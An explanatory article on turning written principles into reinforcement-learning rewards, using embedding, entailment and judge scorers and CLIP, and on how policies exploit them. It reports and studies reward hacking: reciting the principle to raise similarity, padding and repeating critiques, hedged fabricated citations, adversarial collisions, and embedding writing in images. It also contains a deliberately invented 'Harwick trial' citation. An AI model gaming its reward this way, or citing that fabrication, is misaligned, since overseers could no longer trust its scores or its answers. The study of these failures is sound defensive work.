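# Rewarding AI outputs for matching written principles, and how such rewards are exploited

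## How a written principle becomes a reward

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes many outputs, a program scores each one, and the training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The program can be simple for arithmetic or code, since it only has to check the final answer or run tests. No such check exists for a goal like "be honest about what you don't know". One substitute is to write the goal down as a sentence and have a second model score how well each output fits it. Anyone can then read what the training is meant to reward, and a developer can change the goal by editing a line of text. But the training optimizes the second model's score, which only approximates compliance with the written goal.

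The *policy* is the model being trained. For any prompt, it gives every possible output some probability, and training changes those probabilities. The *principle* is the written sentence. The *scorer* is whatever turns an output and a text into a number, called the *reward*.

### One principle and four answers

Suppose the principle is "Say when you are unsure, and do not invent sources", and a patient asks whether magnesium prevents migraine. Some small trials found fewer attacks and others found no benefit. Four possible answers show most of what can go right or wrong.

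| Name | Answer | Admits uncertainty? | Free of invented sources? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | "Perhaps. Some small trials found fewer attacks and others found no benefit, so I am not sure." | Yes | Yes |
| Echo | "It is important to say when one is unsure and never to invent sources." | No | Yes, because it cites nothing |
| Fabrication | "Yes. The 2019 Harwick trial of 1,204 patients showed that magnesium halves the number of attacks." | No | No: there is no Harwick trial |
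| Hedged fabrication | "I am an AI and may be mistaken. The 2019 Harwick trial of 1,204 patients showed that magnesium halves the number of attacks." | In form only | No |

The principle makes a good test because it has two parts and the second is a prohibition. A scorer can give credit for one part and overlook the other, so the hedged fabrication might score well. The prohibition is also hard to check, because an output meets it by leaving something out. No phrase in the honest answer shows that its author refrained from inventing a source, and the echo meets the prohibition by not answering the question. Neither the principle nor the answer includes the fact that the Harwick trial does not exist, so a scorer that sees only those two texts has to get it from somewhere else.

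The example is close to real practice. Anthropic's principles for Claude list "calibrated" among the honesty traits, as the blogger thezvi quotes them in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. "Express uncertainty" was a default behaviour in the first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which thezvi reviewed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. Training can also produce the fabrication without anyone asking for it. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, trained a medical model that looks up documents before answering, and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Compared with a version trained on worked examples alone, its accuracy was 5 points higher, but the share of claims with no citation or an unsupportive one rose from 16.5% to 31.8%.

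### From a score to a changed model

The simplest way to use a scorer is *best-of-n selection*, which leaves the model unchanged. A developer draws n outputs from the policy, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. One widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt it samples a group of G outputs (64 in the original work), scores them, and gives output i an *advantage*:

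Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the output's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over the rewards in its group. Training makes every word of the output more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, with a cap on how far a single update can go.

Suppose a scorer gives the honest answer 0.9, the hedged fabrication 0.7, the echo 0.3 and the fabrication 0.1. Best-of-four returns the honest answer, so the overly high 0.7 does no harm. In GRPO, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.32, so the advantages are +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, and the hedged fabrication becomes more probable. It is a *false positive*, an output that the scorer accepts although it does not meet the principle. GRPO reinforces a false positive whenever it scores above its group's average, even if another output scores higher.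 The hedged fabrication will therefore be reinforced until honest answers are common enough to raise the average above 0.7.

Because of the division, scores of 0.74, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.66 would give exactly the same four advantages. Small differences in score can therefore train the policy as strongly as large ones, even if the small differences are noise. If all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero. As *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out, such a group contributes nothing to learning, however many of its outputs were wrong.

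Most recipes add a charge for moving away from the starting model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the usual objective, which the training tries to make as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward over prompts x and outputs y. The second is the *KL penalty*, weighted by β. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over outputs sampled from the policy π, where π_ref is the starting model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 0.1, if one output scores 0.2 above another, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of about 7.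 With β at 0.04, the factor is about 150.

The KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point because the scorer is an imperfect proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe a hard limit on KL as the consensus remedy, because beyond some distance true performance can level off or fall while training continues to maximise the proxy. The penalty takes no account of whether a change was good, so it holds back outputs that the starting model would almost never write and does little against a bad habit that the starting model already has. Some developers drop it. *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025), for example, removes the term from GRPO to allow more exploration.

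Best-of-n also moves away from the starting model, by a KL divergence that depends only on n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate this as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.6 for four outputs and 5.9 for a thousand. They found that reinforcement learning reaches a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, so they advise against using KL to compare the two methods.

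### What the output is compared with

A general principle applies to every prompt. It is the cheapest text to write, and it contains nothing about magnesium or migraine.

A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria, usually written for one prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. Some criteria describe faults to avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give such faults negative weights. To compute the reward, they ignore the minus signs, add up the weights of the desired criteria that the output meets and the faults it avoids, and divide by the total of all the weights. A rubric for the migraine question might have three lines: "says that trial results conflict" (weight 1.0), "mentions diarrhoea as a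 side effect" (0.3) and "cites a trial that does not exist" (−0.9). The honest answer earns 1.9/2.2, or 0.86. The echo earns 0.9/2.2, or 0.41, just for not citing a nonexistent trial. As with the prohibition, avoiding a fault earns reward even if every criterion is checked perfectly.

The two remaining kinds of text contain information about the question. A *source document* is what the answer should be based on, such as a clinical guideline that the model has looked up. A *reference answer* is a good answer to the same prompt, written by an expert or a stronger model. References and principles are easy to confuse because the scorer receives both as text. But resembling a reference answer is some evidence of quality, because the reference is an example of what the developer wants, while a principle is only a description of it.

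### Embeddings, entailment, judges and preference models

An embedding scorer uses a trained encoder to map each text or image to a vector, called its *embedding*, so that related items lie close together. The score is the *cosine similarity* of two embeddings a and b, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this kind of reward to train a model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese. They measured each output's similarity s to a reference translation, gave a reward of 0 if s was below a threshold τ, and otherwise rescaled it to between 0 and 1 using (s − τ)/(1 − τ). To score against a principle, a developer embeds the principle in place of the reference.

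Entailment runs from one text, the *premise*, to another, the *hypothesis*. A classifier reads both and estimates the probabilities that the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The *entailment score* is the probability of support. In the medical system of Chen and colleagues, the premise is a document that the model retrieved and the hypothesis is one claim from its answer. Each claim gets the highest score among the documents it cites, and a claim with no citation gets zero. If any claim scores below a minimum, the whole faithfulness reward becomes a penalty. To score an output against a written principle, the developer instead uses the output as the premise and rewrites the principle as a hypothesis about it, such as "This answer admits uncertainty".

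A *judge* is a language model whose prompt contains the question, the output, the principle or rubric, and an instruction to return a verdict. Gunjal and colleagues tried several arrangements. In one, the judge answers yes or no for each rubric criterion separately, and the results are combined arithmetically. In another, it reads the whole rubric and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. They also tried a judge with no rubric and one that rated each output against a reference answer.

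The established alternative uses no written principles. People compare two outputs for the same prompt and mark the better one, and a *preference model* learns to predict their choices. This is typically a language model with an extra part that outputs a single number, the reward. The usual assumption, named after Bradley and Terry, is that a labeller prefers output i to output j with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)/s)), where rᵢ and rⱼ are the outputs' rewards and s measures how noisy the choices are. With s at 1, a lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the labels. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) puts the usual requirement at tens of thousands of human labels, and notes that nobody can read that many and summarise the preferences they express.

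### Reward hacking, and two kinds of error behind it

*Reward hacking* occurs when the reward rises while the quality it was meant to stand for stalls or falls. Researchers define it in different ways. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked whether hacking is possible at all. They call a proxy reward hackable if it and the true reward rank some two policies in opposite orders. In their example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic beats one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen by 1 to 0, although the owner values the second robot's work twice as much. They proved that when all policies that can choose at random are considered, a proxy is unhackable only in trivial cases, such as when it is constant. Nearly any useful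 reward is therefore hackable on their definition, so a developer cannot use it to tell whether a particular run has gone wrong.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets the threshold for hacking at the point where true reward falls below that of the starting policy. That seems too lenient for someone watching a training run. In one experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the score on an outside medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy was still better than the starting policy, but more than half of the training had made it worse. Counting stalls and declines as hacking catches this case, but it also means that hacking can't be detected from the reward alone. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) accordingly measures hacking as the gap between the training reward and a quality signal independent of both the judge and the rubrics. A stronger or independent measure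 that is never used as reward is called a *reference evaluation*.

Two different mistakes can cause the gap. *Scorer error* occurs when the judge misapplies the principle, for example by passing the hedged fabrication even though the principle plainly forbids invented sources. *Specification error* occurs when the principle itself leaves out something important, such as dangerous advice. For example, a perfect judge must pass the answer "I am not sure, but ten grams of magnesium a day should be safe" because it admits uncertainty and invents no source, but a patient who followed it could be poisoned.

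Mahmoud and colleagues separated scorer errors from omissions in the rubric. They gave the same outputs and rubrics to a panel of stronger judges, and counted as scorer error anything the training judge had credited but the panel rejected. Then they asked strong judges to compare outputs without a rubric. Where judges with the rubric preferred the trained model but judges without it preferred the original, the rubric was missing something. The distinction determines what to fix, since a better judge would not correct an omission in the rubric.

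### Where these rewards came from

An early version of this kind of reward used no written principle. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Image Captioning with Embedding Reward*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model to describe photographs. Once the caption was complete, the model received a reward equal to the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the caption and the picture. Older systems had learned to predict the next word of a human caption, but this reward was based on the finished sentence and allowed any wording that fitted the image.

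A summary should follow from its article, but the reverse need not hold, and similarity measures can't capture this difference because they have no direction. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (Pasunuru and Bansal, 2018) therefore used an entailment classifier, after a 2017 attempt to correct video-caption rewards in the same way. The classifier's premise was a human-written reference summary instead of the article, partly because classifiers at the time were trained on short texts.

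In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a way to train an assistant to be harmless using about ten written principles. A language model compared pairs of answers according to a principle, and the researchers trained a preference model on its choices. By January 2026, Anthropic's principles had grown into a long document, *Claude's Constitution*, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say has a "crucial role" in training.

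Rubrics came to this kind of training from evaluation. Medical benchmarks already graded answers against criteria written by physicians, and in 2025 Gunjal and colleagues turned such lists into rewards for GRPO. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this step as replacing the rule-based checker used for mathematics and code with a judge. The change made the method usable for questions with no single right answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) finds that rubrics are also used on checkable problems, to grade the reasoning that a correct final answer can hide. Older scorers are still used, as in the Tibetan translation model and the medical model with entailment-checked citations, both from 2026.

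## Scoring text by embedding similarity

Embedding similarity is the simplest way to turn a written principle into a reward. The encoder doesn't have to follow instructions or return a verdict, so scoring is fast enough to use on every output in a long training run. But the score is a poor measure of whether an output obeys a principle, as simple arithmetic shows.

### Building the reward

The developer first chooses an encoder. Common encoders have between a hundred million and several billion parameters, but size matters less than which texts the encoder learned to place close together. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, points out that the standard benchmark for encoders leans towards retrieval, classification and clustering. Retrieval and clustering require texts on the same subject to be close together, so an encoder that does well on the benchmark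 is mainly good at detecting subject matter.

A developer with an unusual task can adapt an encoder to it. For their Tibetan translation model, Zhang and colleagues further trained an encoder that already handled Tibetan, using Tibetan–Chinese sentence pairs, so that it placed a sentence close to its translation and far from other sentences. Before using the encoder as a reward, they tested it on a small set of sentence pairs that varied in how equivalent they were, and more equivalent pairs had higher similarity. They then kept the encoder fixed while training the policy.

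The next and most important choice is the target text, which can be the principle itself, example answers that follow it, or a reference answer to the prompt.

The cosine then needs rescaling, because raw values cluster high. Cao looked at sentence pairs that people had rated between 0 and 0.2 out of 1 for similarity. Most encoders gave these pairs between 0.2 and 0.8, and one family of encoders gave them between 0.6 and 1. A cosine of 0.7 can therefore mean "closely related" with one encoder and "unrelated" with another. This is why Zhang and colleagues gave no reward below a threshold τ and rescaled any similarity s above it to (s − τ)/(1 − τ). They set τ at a minimum level of adequacy that the model had reached after a short warm-up on worked examples, when its average similarity was 0.56. With τ at 0.56, a similarity of 0.78 would earn a reward of 0.5, and a similarity of 0.5 would earn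 nothing.

Under GRPO, the rescaling has no effect by itself, because the advantage formula removes any shift or stretch applied to all the scores in a group. The threshold does have an effect. It gives all outputs below τ the same score, so the policy learns nothing from the differences among them. The stretch matters only if the developer adds other rewards, because it determines how much weight similarity has relative to them.

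Another method is to subtract a baseline. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, trained a model to combine citizens' opinions into a consensus statement, even when one "opinion" is really an instruction meant to hijack the model. The reference was the statement that a model had written without the attack. The similarity reward was:

R = 2 × [cos(output, reference) − cos(output, generic)]

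Here "generic" is the average embedding of 3,000 consensus statements on various questions. The second term varies between outputs, so subtracting it makes a difference under GRPO, whereas subtracting a constant would not. An output made of phrases that suit any consensus statement scores high on both terms and so receives little reward. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) also adjusts the cosine, because it found that any two explanations tended to have a high similarity.

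### Resembling a principle and obeying it

Suppose an encoder had only four dimensions. The first three measure how much a text is about uncertainty, about sources, and about magnesium and migraine. The fourth, polarity, measures whether the text is for or against the behaviour the principle requires. Real encoders have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, none with such a clear meaning, but the arithmetic is the same.

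The principle "Say when you are unsure, and do not invent sources" is about uncertainty and sources, not magnesium, so its vector might be (2, 2, 0, 0.5). The polarity component is small because encoders give polarity little weight. A reference answer to the migraine question has the vector (1, 0.5, 2, 0.5). The table compares some texts with the principle and with this answer. The second row is a text that urges the opposite of the principle, such as "Never say when you are unsure, and feel free to invent sources."

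| Text | Vector | Cosine with the principle | Cosine with the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | (2, 2, 0, 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Opposite of the principle | (2, 2, 0, −0.5) | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| Hedged fabrication | (1, 1, 2, −0.5) | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Honest answer | (0.5, 0.5, 2, 0.5) | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| Fabrication | (0, 1, 2, −0.5) | 0.27 | 0.79 |

The honest answer scores lower on similarity to the principle than a text that recommends lying. It scores low because it answers the question, so most of its content is about magnesium, which is not what the principle is about. The opposite of the principle scores 0.94 because it is about the same things and differs only in polarity. If the four answers to the migraine question formed a GRPO group, the echo would have an advantage of +1.64 and the honest answer −0.63, so training would teach the policy to recite the principle.

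The policy could add the echo and still answer the question. If the embedding of two joined passages is roughly the sum of their vectors, adding the echo raises the honest answer's score from 0.36 to 0.87 and the fabrication's from 0.27 to 0.84. The fabrication with the echo then scores far higher than the honest answer without it. The policy could therefore earn a high reward on every prompt by starting with one memorised sentence, whatever it wrote next.

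Using example answers to other questions doesn't solve the problem. If a developer averages the embeddings of many compliant answers on different subjects, the subjects largely cancel out, leaving a vector like (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5). The echo has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with this vector, and the honest answer has 0.40. The honest answer's magnesium content still lowers its score.

### Why a reference answer is safer

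A reference answer to the same prompt covers the right subject matter, so answering the question now raises the score. In the table, the honest answer now scores highest and the echo falls to 0.48. The target also changes with every prompt and is never shown to the policy, so no single sentence can match it across all prompts.

The same flaw remains in a weaker form. The fabrication scores 0.79 because, like the reference, it is about magnesium, migraine and trials. In a GRPO group of the same four answers, the hedged fabrication would have an advantage of +0.58, so training would still make it more probable. A reference answer largely protects against off-topic answers, but much less against wrong answers on the right topic.

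Translation suits this kind of reward because a translation should have the same meaning as its reference. Zhang and colleagues first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 sentence pairs, then used GRPO on about 90,000 more. Average similarity to the references rose from 0.56 to 0.72. The training rewarded similarity, so BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with the reference, is a better sign of improvement. It rose from 0.40 to 0.45. On a second task, writing headlines for Tibetan news, a measure of word overlap rose from 0.22 to 0.25.

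They also compared the reward with ordinary supervised training on the same data, in which the model learns to reproduce the references word for word. In translation, supervised training did better on every measure of the task. It reached a similarity of 0.83, and GPT-5.2, acting as judge, chose its translations in 59% of comparisons and the similarity-trained model's in 34%. But supervised training damaged the model's Chinese more, and the average score on a reading test was 41.8, against 47.0 for the similarity-trained model. For headlines, where many wordings are acceptable, the judge chose the similarity-trained model's output in 51% of comparisons and the supervised model's in 35%.

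The reward worked, and it helped most where requiring the model to copy one reference was too strict. But the optimization was gentle, with a single pass through the data and a learning rate one-fortieth of that used for supervised training. The result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen with much longer training against the same encoder.

The encoder handled both languages, so a translation that mixed Tibetan and Chinese could still score as similar to its reference. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second reward, worth 1 if the output kept to one script and 0 if it mixed them. With BLEU and similarity as the other rewards, the model's similarity score rose from 0.56 to 0.62 during training with this check, and fell to 0.23 without it. They describe the check as a defence against reward hacking. But if the test used the same encoder as the reward, the model trained without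 the check had failed to learn rather than found a way to score well with mixed text.

Gudiño-Rosero also combined similarity with a separate reward of 1 or 0, depending on whether the consensus statement took the side most citizens had taken, which an encoder can't check. Statements for and against Scottish independence are about the same thing, so similarity alone could easily have given them close scores. The finished system resisted attacks much better than an untrained model, but it also included a detector for hijacking attempts and a restructured input, so the improvement doesn't show how much the similarity reward contributed.

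### Blindness to negation

The small polarity value in the four-dimensional example reflects how real encoders behave. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used MPNet, a widely used encoder, to compare the sentence "Global warming is real" with others. "Global warming is a hoax" had a similarity of 0.81, while "There is no doubt that global warming is real" had only 0.78. They trace the problem to encoders learning from the contexts in which words appear, because a statement and its denial appear in much the same contexts.

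Cao measured the effect on a larger scale, using a standard collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. A program made a negated copy of the first sentence in each pair, and Cao tested whether encoders placed the original closer to this copy or to the other sentence in the pair. Across eight recent encoders, the negated copy was closer in about 23% of cases when people had rated the pair as almost equivalent, and in 52% of cases when they had rated it as roughly similar (between 0.6 and 0.8).

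A harder test mixes negation with antonyms, as in "not unhappy". The encoder must pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates, so guessing would score 33%. The eight encoders averaged 59%, and two older ones did no better than guessing. An encoder built on a 7-billion-parameter language model scored 82%, but another of about the same size scored only 59%, so a developer can't rely on size to fix the problem.

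Results on medical text are similar. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used an encoder to decide whether a model's answer supported, contradicted or was neutral towards a reference. The encoder was right 23% of the time and often treated sentences with opposite meanings as similar. The test was hard for other reasons too, since an entailment classifier designed for shorter texts was right only 27% of the time. A language model they trained for the task reached 90%.

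Two kinds of repair recover some of the missing sensitivity to negation. Cao kept the encoder unchanged and reweighted its dimensions. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so Cao could calculate how much each dimension helps separate paraphrases from negations. Dimensions that help more get exponentially larger weights. With only 200 training examples, this raised the average score on the harder test from 59% to 74%, and the best encoder's score from 82% to 87%. Much of the information about negation was therefore already in the vectors, but the plain cosine gave it too little weight.

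Truong and colleagues retrained MPNet instead. They had a language model write negated and hedged versions of 31,000 sentences, then trained the encoder to move each sentence away from its negations and towards its hedged versions. The similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39. On a search test in which two documents differ by a negation, the encoder got both rankings right in 41% of cases, up from 8%, where guessing would give 25%. However, its average score on general retrieval tasks fell from 43 to 36.

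For a principle about honesty, this retraining has a side effect that may be worse than the original fault. It teaches the encoder to treat "magnesium prevents migraine" and "magnesium probably prevents migraine" as similar. That is a sensible way to teach negation, but the principle "Say when you are unsure" depends on the difference between those two sentences.

Even if an encoder handles negation better, the reward still measures resemblance to the principle rather than compliance with it. If polarity counts four times as much in the four-dimensional example, the score for the opposite of the principle drops from 0.94 to 0.33 and the score for the honest answer rises from 0.36 to 0.59, but the echo still scores 1.00. A developer who tests an encoder only on negated sentences could conclude that the reward is safe, when the policy can still get the maximum score by reciting the principle.

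### Unrelated texts with high similarity

Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) showed in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* that, unlike in the earlier examples, a text can get an undeserved score without even sharing a subject with the target. Given a target text x and a model's similarity score S, they searched for a text c that maximizes S(x, c) while staying unrelated to x. To keep c unrelated, they banned the important words in x and the 500 to 2,000 words that the model scored as most similar to x.

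There are too many possible texts to try them all, so the attack used the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the score. Gradients require continuous inputs and words are discrete, so the attack replaced each word with a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, adjusted the probabilities to raise the score, and then searched for actual words that kept it high. It repeated these steps until the score stopped rising. For a question about whether cannabis oil cures cancer, one result was "Pay off your mortgage der Seller chem Wad marijuana scarcity prince".

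A filter can easily catch such nonsense, so they also searched for fluent texts. For these they maximized a weighted sum:

(1 − β) · S(x, c) + β · log P(c)

P(c) is the probability that a language model gives to the text, and β determines how much fluency counts.

The attacks were effective against the models of the time. On questions from Quora, a paraphrase detector classified the nonsensical texts as paraphrases of their targets with an average confidence of 97%. In a search system, inserting a collision into irrelevant news articles moved their median rank from about 1000 to around 10. However, both systems processed the two texts together instead of comparing separate embeddings. The test closest to an embedding reward used a model that chose a reply in a conversation by comparing the vector for the conversation with a vector for each candidate reply. In that test, nonsensical collisions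 ranked first more than 99% of the time and fluent ones 86% of the time.

These results are from 2020, and the targets were early models such as BERT. Researchers have since attacked newer encoders. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes a way to generate a document whose embedding almost matches that of a target document while sharing as few words with it as possible. *TROPT* (2026) tests 14 search methods on four encoders, the largest of which, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, has 8 billion parameters. Each method adds 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) to a malicious passage to bring its embedding close to the average embedding of real search queries on a topic. The comparison shows which search method works best, but not how vulnerable the newest encoders are.

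### What a policy can find without gradients

Unlike these attackers, a policy in training has no access to the encoder's gradients and can learn only from outputs it produces.

This rules out most nonsensical collisions. The cannabis example has eleven words, so even if the policy gave each word a probability of one in a thousand, the whole string would have a probability of 10⁻³³. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight outputs for each of about 90,000 examples, or about 720,000 in total, and a run of that size would almost certainly never produce that string.

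Fluent collisions are harder to dismiss, because the usual training objective favours them. Writing out the KL penalty gives:

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[r + β · log π_ref(y|x)] + β · H(π)

The last term, H(π), is the entropy of the policy, which rewards variety. The rest is a similarity score plus a weighted log probability under a language model. Song and colleagues maximized the same sum to find their fluent collisions, though they set the weights differently. The KL penalty therefore works like their fluency constraint. It discourages gibberish but still allows fluent text that scores well for the wrong reasons. Their results suggest that such text exists for at least some encoders, though they needed gradients to find it.

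*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares ways of raising the scores of search models and reward models. Only one of them, which uses gradients to swap individual tokens, needs access to the model's parameters. Another inserts the search query into the document, which works like the echo because repeating the target text raises the similarity.

A policy can easily find the same trick because it can learn it in small steps, each scoring higher than the last. In the four-dimensional example, adding half a recital of the principle to the honest answer raises its score from 0.36 to 0.74, and adding a full recital raises it to 0.87. Zhang and colleagues and Gudiño-Rosero both scored outputs against references, so their runs couldn't show this behaviour. It is a prediction based on the arithmetic and the attacks on search models, but a developer who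 uses a principle as the target should expect it.

Averaging the scores from two unrelated encoders should weaken collisions that depend on the quirks of one. When Song and colleagues tried their paraphrase collisions on a model built from a different pretrained base, none of them worked. Averaging would not help against outputs that echo the principle, because an exact copy has a cosine of 1 with it in any encoder.

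### Padding and repetition

Training on similarity to human writing has produced a different kind of hack. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to critique two answers and choose the better one. With only two choices, a model can often be right for bad reasons. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly. The researchers therefore added a reward for critiques that resembled one written by a person. A language model, rather than an encoder, measured the resemblance by listing the points in each critique and matching them.

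The researchers first rewarded *recall*, the share of the human's points that the model's critique also made. The policy learned to write a huge number of criticisms, since each extra one might match a point and wrong ones weren't penalized. The reward rose, but performance on benchmarks fell. Before training, the researchers had tested recall on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. It agreed with their labels 94% of the time, more than any other measure they tried, but those critiques came from models not yet trained to raise recall.

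Switching the reward to F1 stopped the padding. F1 combines recall with *precision*, the share of the model's points that the human also made. If a person makes three points and the model makes thirty, including all three, recall is 1 but precision is 0.1 and F1 is 0.18. After about 70 steps of a single pass through the training data, two models trained with the F1 reward began to outperform versions rewarded only for making the right choice, and they stayed ahead.

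When training ran longer, the policy found another weakness and began repeating the same critique. Its outputs became very long and the similarity reward rose, but its choices between answers got worse. In response, the researchers told the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

A cosine reward is more vulnerable to repetition than to indiscriminate padding. Adding criticisms that the reference doesn't contain would turn the output's vector away from the reference's and lower the reward. But if the embedding of a long text is roughly the sum of its parts' embeddings, writing everything twice doubles the vector's length without changing its direction. The cosine stays the same, so the reward doesn't penalize the repetition.

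## Scoring images and agents with CLIP

Embedding scores can also compare text with pictures. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, places pictures and captions in the same space. Developers use it to score a generated image against its prompt, or an agent's behaviour in a game against a written instruction. The simplest trick against a text encoder is to repeat the principle in the answer. A similar trick is possible with CLIP because pictures can contain writing, and at least one image generator has learned to add writing to raise its score.

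### How CLIP compares a picture with a sentence

The name stands for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. CLIP has one encoder for text and another for images, and both produce vectors of the same length. The training data are pictures with their captions. Each training step takes N pairs, computes the cosine s between every picture and every caption, and adjusts both encoders to reduce this loss for each picture xᵢ:

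−log [ exp(s(xᵢ, cᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp(s(xᵢ, cⱼ)/T) ]

The sum covers all N captions, and T controls how sharply the loss separates close scores. The loss is small when the picture's own caption cᵢ scores well above the rest. A second loss does the same for each caption, comparing the score of its own picture with the scores of the other pictures.

The other captions in the batch are mostly about different things, so the encoders can usually match an image to its caption by subject alone. Training seldom requires them to distinguish six turtles from eight, or a dog chasing a man from a man chasing a dog. Text encoders trained for retrieval have the same weakness, for much the same reason.

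CLIP's scores also have a narrow range. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) compared ten famous paintings with their titles. Each painting had a similarity of 0.27 to 0.33 with its own title and 0.03 to 0.20 with the other titles. Even a perfect match scores far below 1 because of the *modality gap*: text and image vectors occupy separate regions of the space, and training never fully brings them together.

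Because both encoders are neural networks, a developer can calculate how each pixel should change to raise the score and follow that gradient to make a single image. A developer can also use the score as the reward for training a policy, such as an image generator or an agent, which learns only from the outputs it samples. Gradient experiments reveal which undeserved high scores exist, but developers need reinforcement learning to see which of them a policy will reach.

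### Raising the score without changing the picture

*FuseDream* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) made images from text without training anything. It used BigGAN, a generator that turns a vector ξ into a picture g(ξ), and searched for the vector that maximizes s(text, g(ξ)). The plain version could not produce a clearly recognisable blue dog.

Two tests showed why. The first changed every pixel value in a natural image very slightly, in whichever direction raised the image's similarity to a text. The new image looked almost identical to the original but scored much higher. Small changes can do this because an image contains so many colour values, about 150,000 in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. If each change adds one millionth to the score, together they add 0.15, half the score of a well-matched caption.

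In the second test, they started from a generated picture of a dog and maximized its similarity to "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture still showed a dog, with slightly different colours. This matters more to a developer than the first test, because nobody was trying to deceive the encoder. Ordinary optimization found an easier way to raise the score than drawing a cat.

Their remedy was to average the score over random variations of the image:

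s_aug(text, image) = E[s(text, image′)]

Here image′ is a copy that a program has randomly recoloured, shifted, resized or partly blanked out. A pattern of tiny pixel changes now has to work in most of the copies, which is much harder. A real cat still looks like a cat after these alterations, and CLIP's training pictures varied in the same ways, so averaging does little harm to the scores of pictures that really show a cat. With the averaged score, the same search quickly turned the dog into a white cat.

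Raising the averaged score also raised the plain score by a similar amount, but the reverse was not true. A developer can therefore check any run that rewards the plain score by also tracking the averaged score. If only the plain score rises, the policy is probably exploiting fine patterns that a person wouldn't see.

Averaging can't help with faults that every copy shares. To draw "An elephant on top of a roof", which BigGAN can't generate well as a single image, Liu and colleagues pasted a small generated picture onto a larger one and optimized both. Maximizing only the averaged score left an obvious seam around the pasted part. Adding a second objective that penalized the seam removed it, but the two versions had similar averaged scores, so realism had barely affected the CLIP score. That is reasonable for a measure of whether a picture matches its caption, but it means that rewarding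 a policy only with CLIP does little to keep its images realistic.

### One image that matches everything

A single image can also score highly for many captions. Freiberger and colleagues searched for an image that maximized the lowest of its similarities to the ten painting titles. They tried three methods: following the gradient from random noise, following it from an existing photograph while changing each pixel by at most 15 of its 255 levels, and an evolutionary search that used only the scores. They then repeated the search with the names of 25 object classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and counted how many real photographs of those objects the new image outscored.

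| Method | Similarity to the ten titles | Real photographs outscored | Same image after the defence | New image made against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, from noise | 0.54–0.55 | 99.9% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| Gradient, from a photograph | 0.45–0.49 | 99.8% | 1.9% | 44.6% |
| Evolutionary search | 0.32–0.38 | 97.9% | 1.3% | 38.6% |

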